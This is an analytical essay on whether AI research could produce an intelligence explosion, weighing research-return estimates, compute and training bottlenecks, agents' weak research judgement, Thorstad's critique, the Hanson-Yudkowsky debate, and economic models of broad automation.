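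He describes a path he finds plausible, in which progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and finally it levels off near some limit. On this path, the intelligence explosion is the middle stretch, when each advance speeds up the next. The faster exponential that follows would be more dramatic to live through, although the growth rate would no longer be rising.

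The stages would be difficult to recognise while they were happening. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never approach an asymptote, even though rising growth rates imply one under the standard equation. More generally, no measurement over a limited period can prove a curve's long-run behaviour, because that depends on its whole future course. Ord still counts an r above 1 over some period as limited evidence for an explosion.

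The choice of measure can also produce an asymptote. Suppose a system makes one mistake an hour, then one a day, then one a year, and finally none. The average time between mistakes has become infinite, but the system has only become perfect at one kind of task.

### More copies or more kinds of task

Ord observes that the standard equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows rapidly but their ability stays the same. The equation assumes that enough poor researchers are equal to one excellent researcher. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible for AI research. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

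Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, and it determines how many copies a laboratory can run. Capability is the share of tasks AI can perform, and people have to do the rest. Compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. The limit depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, with half of the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, output could be at most about six times what people would achieve alone. With 90% automated, the ceiling is about 370 times. If extra work on one task could not make up for another at all, the ceilings would be 2 and 10 times.

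If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and has enough compute to run the AI equivalent of 2,000 more. Its output can never exceed that of 3,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do.

An explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. Each has its own r. For efficiency, r is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. The smaller r determines the long-run outcome, so even very fast progress on one can't make up for a value below 1 on the other.

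Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and laboratory staff. He combines four estimates of efficiency progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. He gives half the weight to the fall in the price of running openly available models on a test of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07.

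Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon from the testing organisation METR, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model succeeds at tasks of that length 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From 96 tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions, he estimates how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths, and from this that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't yet do. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

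Both central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges of his inputs, with these results:

| Returns above 1 | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
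| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of combinations. On his account, a lack of more efficient copies is more likely to prevent an explosion than a lack of new abilities.

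However, the efficiency estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. Using only the price data would give returns of about 1.36. One of the other three sources attributes most past gains to methods that help mainly at large scale, and counting only the gains that don't depend on scale would give about 0.1. The estimate depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that figure would put the returns above 4. Counting the compute used for experiments as part of the effort would put them at about 0.8. There are reasonable arguments for each choice, since the leading laboratories also use ideas from universities and rival companies.

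The capability estimate relies on very little data about long tasks, so it is less secure than its large margin above 1 suggests. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Much AI research takes weeks or months, so any estimate of how much of it a longer horizon would automate is an extrapolation.

Tadepalli acknowledges that his model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is the possibility that a discovery beyond human capacity most readily suggests. The model counts a task towards capability once AI can do it as well as people can. If AI becomes far better than the best human researcher at choosing what to investigate, the model treats this as greater efficiency on one task, as though enough ordinary copies could achieve the same. Tadepalli also assumes that people always have some tasks left to do,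 so the model can't describe what happens after full automation.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Historical data can't be used to estimate r precisely, because research staff, compute and software all grew together and any of them could have caused much of the progress. Experiments could separate their effects, and researchers have proposed several.

One could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves its software. If the groups with small budgets did nearly as well, automated researchers could probably keep making progress on fixed hardware. If they did much worse, the historical estimates of r would be too high for research on fixed hardware.

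Another experiment would test how well improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. When they carry over reliably, researchers can do most of their work with little compute. A convincing test needs at least one full-scale run, which only a few companies can afford, and those companies may not want to publish the results.

A third experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, and see which change helps more. If most of the gain came from data written by human experts, running more copies of an AI researcher might not produce the next gain.

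AI agents also make it easier to measure λ directly. A laboratory could give the same research problem to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an agent, allow each group the same compute for experiments, and record how quickly each makes progress. Human researchers are too few and too different from one another for a comparison like that.

Better records alone would provide some of the most useful evidence. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24%. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The laboratories already have most of this information, but outsiders would need the times for several successive generations to see whether they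 were getting shorter.

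## What can slow or stop the feedback

In the growth equation, AI progress slows only because ideas get harder to find. The equation treats labour as the only input to research, but real projects also need chips, time and good judgement about what to try next. A shortage of any of these could stop the feedback even if historical estimates of r look favourable.

### Ideas get harder to find

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep that pace as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

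Ideas got harder to find both in chips and in the economy as a whole, but that alone doesn't show whether progress in AI software would speed up. For chips, the 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so r is nearly 5. For the whole economy, where income per person doubles about every 35 years, r is 13/35, or less than 0.4. Forethought's range for AI software includes values on both sides of the threshold.

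Some direct evidence about AI agents also comes from a METR experiment described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). An agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agent's first improvements cost less than that, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

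The result suggests that more work from the same agent is a poor substitute for a better agent, but it comes from one run on one task. A more capable model might reach the next branches.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 80 of them designing an experiment, writing code and analysing results, and the other 20 waiting for the experiment to run. If AI does the 80 days' work instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it is only five times as fast.

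Most of that gain comes long before AI becomes superhuman. If AI does the same work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6 times. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 4.8 times. Beyond that point, even enormous improvements in AI's coding would hardly change the pace of research.

The example assumes that the 20 days are fixed, but a better researcher might stop a hopeless experiment on the first day, or think of a smaller one that answers the same question. If that halved the waiting, the maximum speed-up would double to ten. So anyone who uses this calculation to rule out an explosion has to show that researchers can't redesign the slow part of the work.

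### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips

Much of the waiting in AI research is for chips, which a million automated researchers would have to share.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, research has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. For an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs equally important, the pace of progress is

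2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/labour)

where today's amounts of both count as 1. Ten times as much labour raises the pace to 1.8, and unlimited labour can only raise it to 2. The maximum rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
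| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. And manufacturing has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

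Davidson also replies that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these grow along with the models. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't a strict limit, but weaker evidence that they don't matter, because the number of researchers was also rising.

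Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the input is compute, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. If the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

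The same 27 observations therefore support both sides. They also depend on the rough assumption that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction was constant, but a changing fraction could distort both estimates. The second estimate is especially doubtful because a constant fraction means the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that number is the input whose effect the estimate was meant to measure. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, have since said that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

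The central question may be whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones, as Josephson suggests in a guest post for Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If researchers need large training runs to benefit from new ideas, or even to test them, a fixed stock of chips would soon hold research back. But laboratories may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to keep buying chips. With a fixed stock, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on small models.

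Davidson guesses that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1, so compute would limit an explosion only in its later stages. Allowing for this bottleneck, he gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) 100,000-fold within a year.

### Training takes time

Adding researchers does not make a training run finish sooner. Better algorithms can shorten the run, as Forethought points out, but developers also want to use them to make the next model more capable. Suppose efficiency improves fourfold. A laboratory could train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, or one with four times the effective compute in the same time, but not both. It could also split the gain and train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time. So far developers have generally chosen larger runs, and training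 compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010.

Some improvements arrive quickly because they don't require a new model. Developers can give an existing model better tools, better instructions or brief additional training. An analysis that Forethought cites found that individual methods like these often improved performance in a particular area by the same amount as using five times the training compute.

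Anything that depends on people or factories takes longer. An AI tutor's developers might need a school year to find out whether it improves exam results, and automating their research would not shorten that test. A software-only explosion could avoid such tests for a while, but it might produce models that are better at AI research than at teaching.

If training takes some minimum time, each generation would take at least that long. Ord showed that a minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote but not an intelligence explosion.

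### Judgement may lag behind execution

Most tests of AI agents as researchers set a goal and a score in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left much more for the agents to decide. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents produced.

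The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers, and people had to fix only one software fault. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had first considered, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

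The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

This might be easy to fix if AI reviewers are reliable, since developers could use them to train better researchers. But both papers in the test were bad, so the results don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

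The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Cunningham and colleagues count Anthropic's comparison of next steps as evidence for acceleration, because Mythos Preview's 64% was up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But the comparison tested improving on a researcher's known mistake, which is easier than choosing a good direction for a week of work. The agents in the NeurIPS test failed mainly at choosing a good direction.

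How much this matters depends on how often AI research needs such choices. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents with mediocre judgement could still speed it up a great deal, especially if people chose the direction, as Alpöge did for the Riemann proof.

### Performance approaches a ceiling

Some parts of an AI system can't improve much further. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could produce a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves the parts it is good at and progress then stalls because the other parts haven't kept up.

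The best reply is that a ceiling on one part doesn't imply a nearby ceiling on the whole. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. Nobody in 2019 could have predicted that from the speed of a single kernel. Benchmarks can also make progress seem to hit a ceiling, because a score can't go above 100% even if the model keeps getting better.

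There must be some limit to what a given stock of chips can do, but progress could still speed up enough to count as an intelligence explosion before reaching it. In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that any software explosion eventually fizzles out. They give about a 60% chance that it would first fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

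### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad brought several of these objections together in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which first circulated in 2022. The paper disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require growth that is both very fast and very long-lasting. Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary, so he thinks its defenders need extraordinary evidence.

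Thorstad doesn't think proponents of an intelligence explosion have given enough evidence for it. Chalmers, for example, suggested that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design, since Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would not have. Thorstad objects that a comparison within the human range can't show that the pattern would continue over many generations of machines. He also expects progress to slow as new ideas become harder to find and as bottlenecks and limited physical resources get in the way. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, he points out, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

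That last argument depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. If a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially, and nothing in chess determines whether ratings or odds measure intelligence.

A stronger answer to Thorstad is to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next, rather than measuring intelligence. The obstacles in his other objections would then prevent an acceleration only if they outweighed the help that better AI gives. A few years of acceleration would meet the definition used by Chan and colleagues, even if it stopped before machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

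Thorstad is right that nobody has shown growth would continue long enough to produce the machines he has in mind. His argument is a good reason to reject confident predictions of such machines, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI research could speed up sharply for a year or two.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback already outweighs the obstacles. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite by a finite date, so their question is about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up without extra people or chips. They follow an improvement through three steps:

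1. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. More capable models increase research effort. There is almost no direct evidence about the size of this step.

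The acceleration can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain in productivity was probably less than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, a fourfold gain over 16 points averages only about 9% per point. For the average to reach 15%, Claude would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

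This calculation is useful mainly for showing what to measure, because its conclusion changes easily with its inputs. Other estimates of software progress are much higher, and one is tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But the 9% is more likely to be too high than too low, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only part of research.

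An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be above 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

It could rise further if agents learned to complete whole projects, including the choices they failed at in the NeurIPS test. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds its agents increasingly valuable. But it also means research effort was growing faster than before, and if software progress didn't speed up to match, the returns to research were falling.

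Growth in the wider economy could pay for more chips and relieve some of the bottlenecks. But local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calculation very loose. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

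### How to recognise each limit

Most of these limits would first appear as disappointing progress, so anyone judging a claim needs evidence to tell them apart. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to get some, by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would hardly help but doubling both would help a great deal, compute is probably the bottleneck.

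| Limit | What would show it taking hold |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Researchers and chips for experiments both increase, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer |
| Some work can't be sped up | AI finishes its share of a project faster and faster, but the whole project takes as long as before |
| Too little compute for experiments | Adding agents barely changes the pace, while adding chips raises it |
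| Training takes too long | Training takes up most of the time between one model and the next, and that time stops shrinking |
| Poor research judgement | Agents carry out experiments well, but experts keep rejecting their choice of experiments and conclusions |
| A performance ceiling | Gains shrink near a known physical or mathematical limit, even with more researchers and chips |
| Feedback too weak | Each new model makes research only slightly more productive, by less than about 15% per index point if r is 1 |

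## Runaway progress from broad capability

Even if these limits hold and automated research improves AI only at a steady pace, progress could still accelerate in the wider economy. If AI could do most kinds of work, machines could produce the goods that pay for more machines, and economic growth would no longer depend on a supply of human workers that takes decades to expand. Growth might then keep speeding up without any AI system improving itself.

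On this account, the range of work AI can do matters more than how brilliant its best results are. People were debating the two accounts before today's AI systems existed.

### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the exchange. ("Foom" was their word for the sudden jump.)

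Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle that leads back to the first. UberTool finds an especially good circle, keeps its improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

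Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team worked on this idea for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

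Yudkowsky expected something much more concentrated. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's claim as a single AI going from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson guessed that this meant its capability would double about 60 times, or once every three hours.

In his debate post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that feedback amplifies small irregularities, so nobody can calculate the path in advance. He thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because it would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate. A commenter replied that if nobody can calculate the path, nobody can call a gradual one unlikely. The growth equation supports the commenter, because with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, progress speeds up for years without requiring returns to diminish at an exact rate.

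The two men agreed more about what would make one competitor's lead large. Hanson's list included product quality that depends on a few crucial choices, and early wins that make later wins easier. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products keep competitors closer together. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

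In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he had always found it plausible that machines would become better than people at nearly every mental task. But he objected to the idea of a "local explosion", in which one project using a tiny fraction of the world's resources overtakes everyone else within weeks. Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded two of his reasons in notes of a conversation with him: complex systems usually improve through many small changes, and a firm's innovation rarely has uses far outside its own industry.

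AI has since developed in ways that fit neither picture well. A single kind of model now writes code, proves theorems and helps with biology, a much wider range than Hanson expected from one innovation. But several companies build the leading models, which use a large share of the world's AI chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the steady rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to an accumulation of small improvements.

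### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, developed the idea of dispersed progress furthest in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought writers on superintelligence relied too much on the picture of a single mind with its own goals. Developers build AI systems to perform tasks, so he described AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. If the collection grows to cover nearly every task, society has superhuman ability in nearly every field, even though no single system has all of those abilities.

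AI research also consists of tasks. One service could propose a new model design, another could prepare data, and others could run the training and test the result. As developers automate more of these tasks, AI technology improves faster, which gives them better services for the next round of research. The improvement happens across many separate systems, none of which rewrites itself or needs goals of its own. People can still choose the goals.

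Drexler therefore describes the same feedback without a self-improving agent. If the AI services he describes made each round of AI development shorter than the last, that would be an intelligence explosion under the definition used here, which does not require a single system. His account differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in where the improvement takes place and who controls it.

AlphaEvolve fits Drexler's description quite well because it relies on people for its problems and evaluators. He was less accurate in another respect, since developers now often use one general model for hundreds of tasks and increasingly sell it as an agent that carries out whole projects. A general model can still be a component in a larger system that people direct, but companies may not keep using it that way.

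### How an economy of machines could accelerate

Drexler gave no equation for how fast a whole economy would grow. Economists had supplied several a year earlier. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that has been going on for at least 200 years. The mechanism has three parts:

1. AI and other machines do work, which produces output.
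2. Part of the output pays for more chips, robots and power stations, which do more work.
3. Some of the work is research, which produces ideas that make every machine more productive.

As long as people remain essential, the second part soon weakens. Under a standard assumption about how machines and workers combine, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. Each further doubling brings the same percentage gain but costs twice as much, until all of the economy's investment goes to replacing worn-out machines.

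Now suppose machines can do all the work, including building machines, and that machines worth 100 produce output worth 50 a year. If the economy invests 30% of that output, it adds machines worth 15. If 5% of the old machines wear out, it ends the year with machines worth 110. The next year it produces 55, invests 16.5, loses 5.5 and ends with 121. The stock grows by 10% every year and doubles about every seven years. This exponential growth is fast by historical standards, but its rate stays constant because twice as many machines build twice as many new ones.

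New ideas change this. Suppose research raises the output of each machine by 3% a year, with everything else as before:

| Year | Yearly output per unit of machines | Growth rate of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 23 | 1 | 28% |
| 47 | 2 | 58% |

The ideas arrive at a steady 3% rate. Growth accelerates because each idea applies to machines that build other machines, so the stock of machines grows faster and faster. AI never becomes more capable in this example, and nothing speeds up research.

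Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date. If AI also does all the research, a richer economy can run more automated researchers, so ideas arrive faster too. Under some conditions this gives a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date. The growth equation for software also reaches infinity by a finite date. That result is no more believable here, but growth could still accelerate beforehand. Aghion and colleagues note that a model can produce a singularity "without relying on an intelligence explosion per se".

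### How much work machines would have to do

The same paper gives a condition for an explosion when people still do some of the work. In a slightly simplified form it is

γ = b ÷ (β × (1 − a))

Here a is the share of ordinary production that machines do, and b is their share of research. β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find, but for technology in general rather than just software. A 1% improvement in technology eventually allows the economy to support 1/(1 − a)% more machines, and a 1% increase in machines eventually improves technology by b/β%. Multiplying the two gives γ, the further percentage improvement in technology that results from the first 1%. Growth explodes if γ is above 1 and dies down if γ is below 1, unless something else, such as a growing population, sustains it.

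Ideas in the whole economy have become harder to find much faster than ideas in AI software, and the figures from Bloom and colleagues make 3 a reasonable value of β for illustration. If machines do the same share of production and research, the results are:

| Share of both that machines do | γ |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |

Broad automation can produce an explosion even when ideas are very quickly getting harder to find. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips lacks this advantage, because it can add researchers only by improving its software.

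The table depends on the assumption that plentiful machine work can fairly easily make up for scarce human work. Aghion and colleagues think the opposite assumption is the natural one, drawing on an observation by the economist William Baumol. Industries that become more productive quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, and spending moves to work that is essential and hard to improve. If people do even a small part of that work, their part eventually limits everything else, so growth explodes only when machines can do every task.

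In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, yet the economy settles at an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. The few tasks left to them are so necessary and expensive that they limit the growth of the whole economy.

AI that does "most work" may therefore not be enough for runaway progress. Two centuries of automation have not made growth explode, which is a reason for caution. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones later wrote that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors. If he is right, machines could eventually do the tasks that every earlier technology left to people, although automating the last few might take a very long time.

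### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the most direct argument for the rival account in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were replying to the heads of AI companies, who often say AI will change the world mainly through scientific research.

The argument starts from research's past contribution to productivity growth. American workers' output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms. Public research may have added as much again, which would bring research's share to 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. Investment in more equipment for each worker accounted for around half, and better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods explain much of the rest. Spending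 follows a similar pattern, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital and $1 trillion to private research.

Human labour in general is a much larger target for automation than research. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which Epoch AI puts at about five times the effect of 1% more research. Firms also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to pursue this larger market by automating ordinary jobs in many industries. The larger economy would then invest in still more machines, and growth might become at least ten times faster than today. They call this a "general automation explosion".

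The one-fifth figure probably understates research's contribution to growth, because new ideas also make it worthwhile to buy more equipment. In the model that Aghion and colleagues start from, a 1% rise in technology eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7% when labour's share is 0.6. Applying that to the 0.4 points raises research's share of growth from about 21% to about 35%. This is still a minority of growth, so the correction weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it.

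Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four called for laboratory skill, equipment or long projects with other people. They think that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many routine jobs and the public will have noticed.

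The example is much better evidence about medicine than about AI, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers and don't handle tissue samples. Epoch AI replies that researchers still need to operate software, coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects, and that AI able to do those things could do many other office jobs too.

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* does not rely on doubts about how far AI will go. In a discussion of it on LessWrong, one of its two authors said he expected AI to eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain, but he still thought most of the value would come from broad automation.

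### The reply that AI research comes first

The part of the economy that speeds up first need not be the part that produces most of the value. A power station earns far less revenue than the factories that run on it, but it has to open before they can. Similarly, automated AI research could be a small part of the economy and still speed up first, if it creates the AI that later does everything else.

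*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect that order:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries. If the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them where they replace the most expensive people.
- An exceptionally able researcher may achieve far more than an average one, while raw ability matters less in many other jobs.
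- Research tolerates mistakes, because one excellent idea can pay for many bad ones. Surgery does not.
- Regulation rarely requires a person to do AI research.
- AI companies understand their own work and hold detailed records of it, which they can use for training.

The reply's author also says that governments may care less about total output than about AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons. Automating research in those fields could matter more to the balance of power than a larger boost to consumer industries. The author concludes that AI research is more likely than not to lead, but admits having thought about the question less than Epoch's researchers have.

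Most of these reasons concern the order of events, and they are fairly convincing on that. The rapid automation that Anthropic reports in its research fits that order, though the figures are the company's own. But the reasons do little to show that automated research would keep accelerating without more chips. Erdil and Barnett still have a strong case there, since more chips require factories, electricity and a lot of ordinary work.

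### Three loops of different speeds

In Forethought's paper on types of intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill connect the two accounts. They describe three loops through which AI could produce better or more plentiful AI:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
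| Chip technology | Designing better chips and better ways to make them | Months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building chip factories and running them | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

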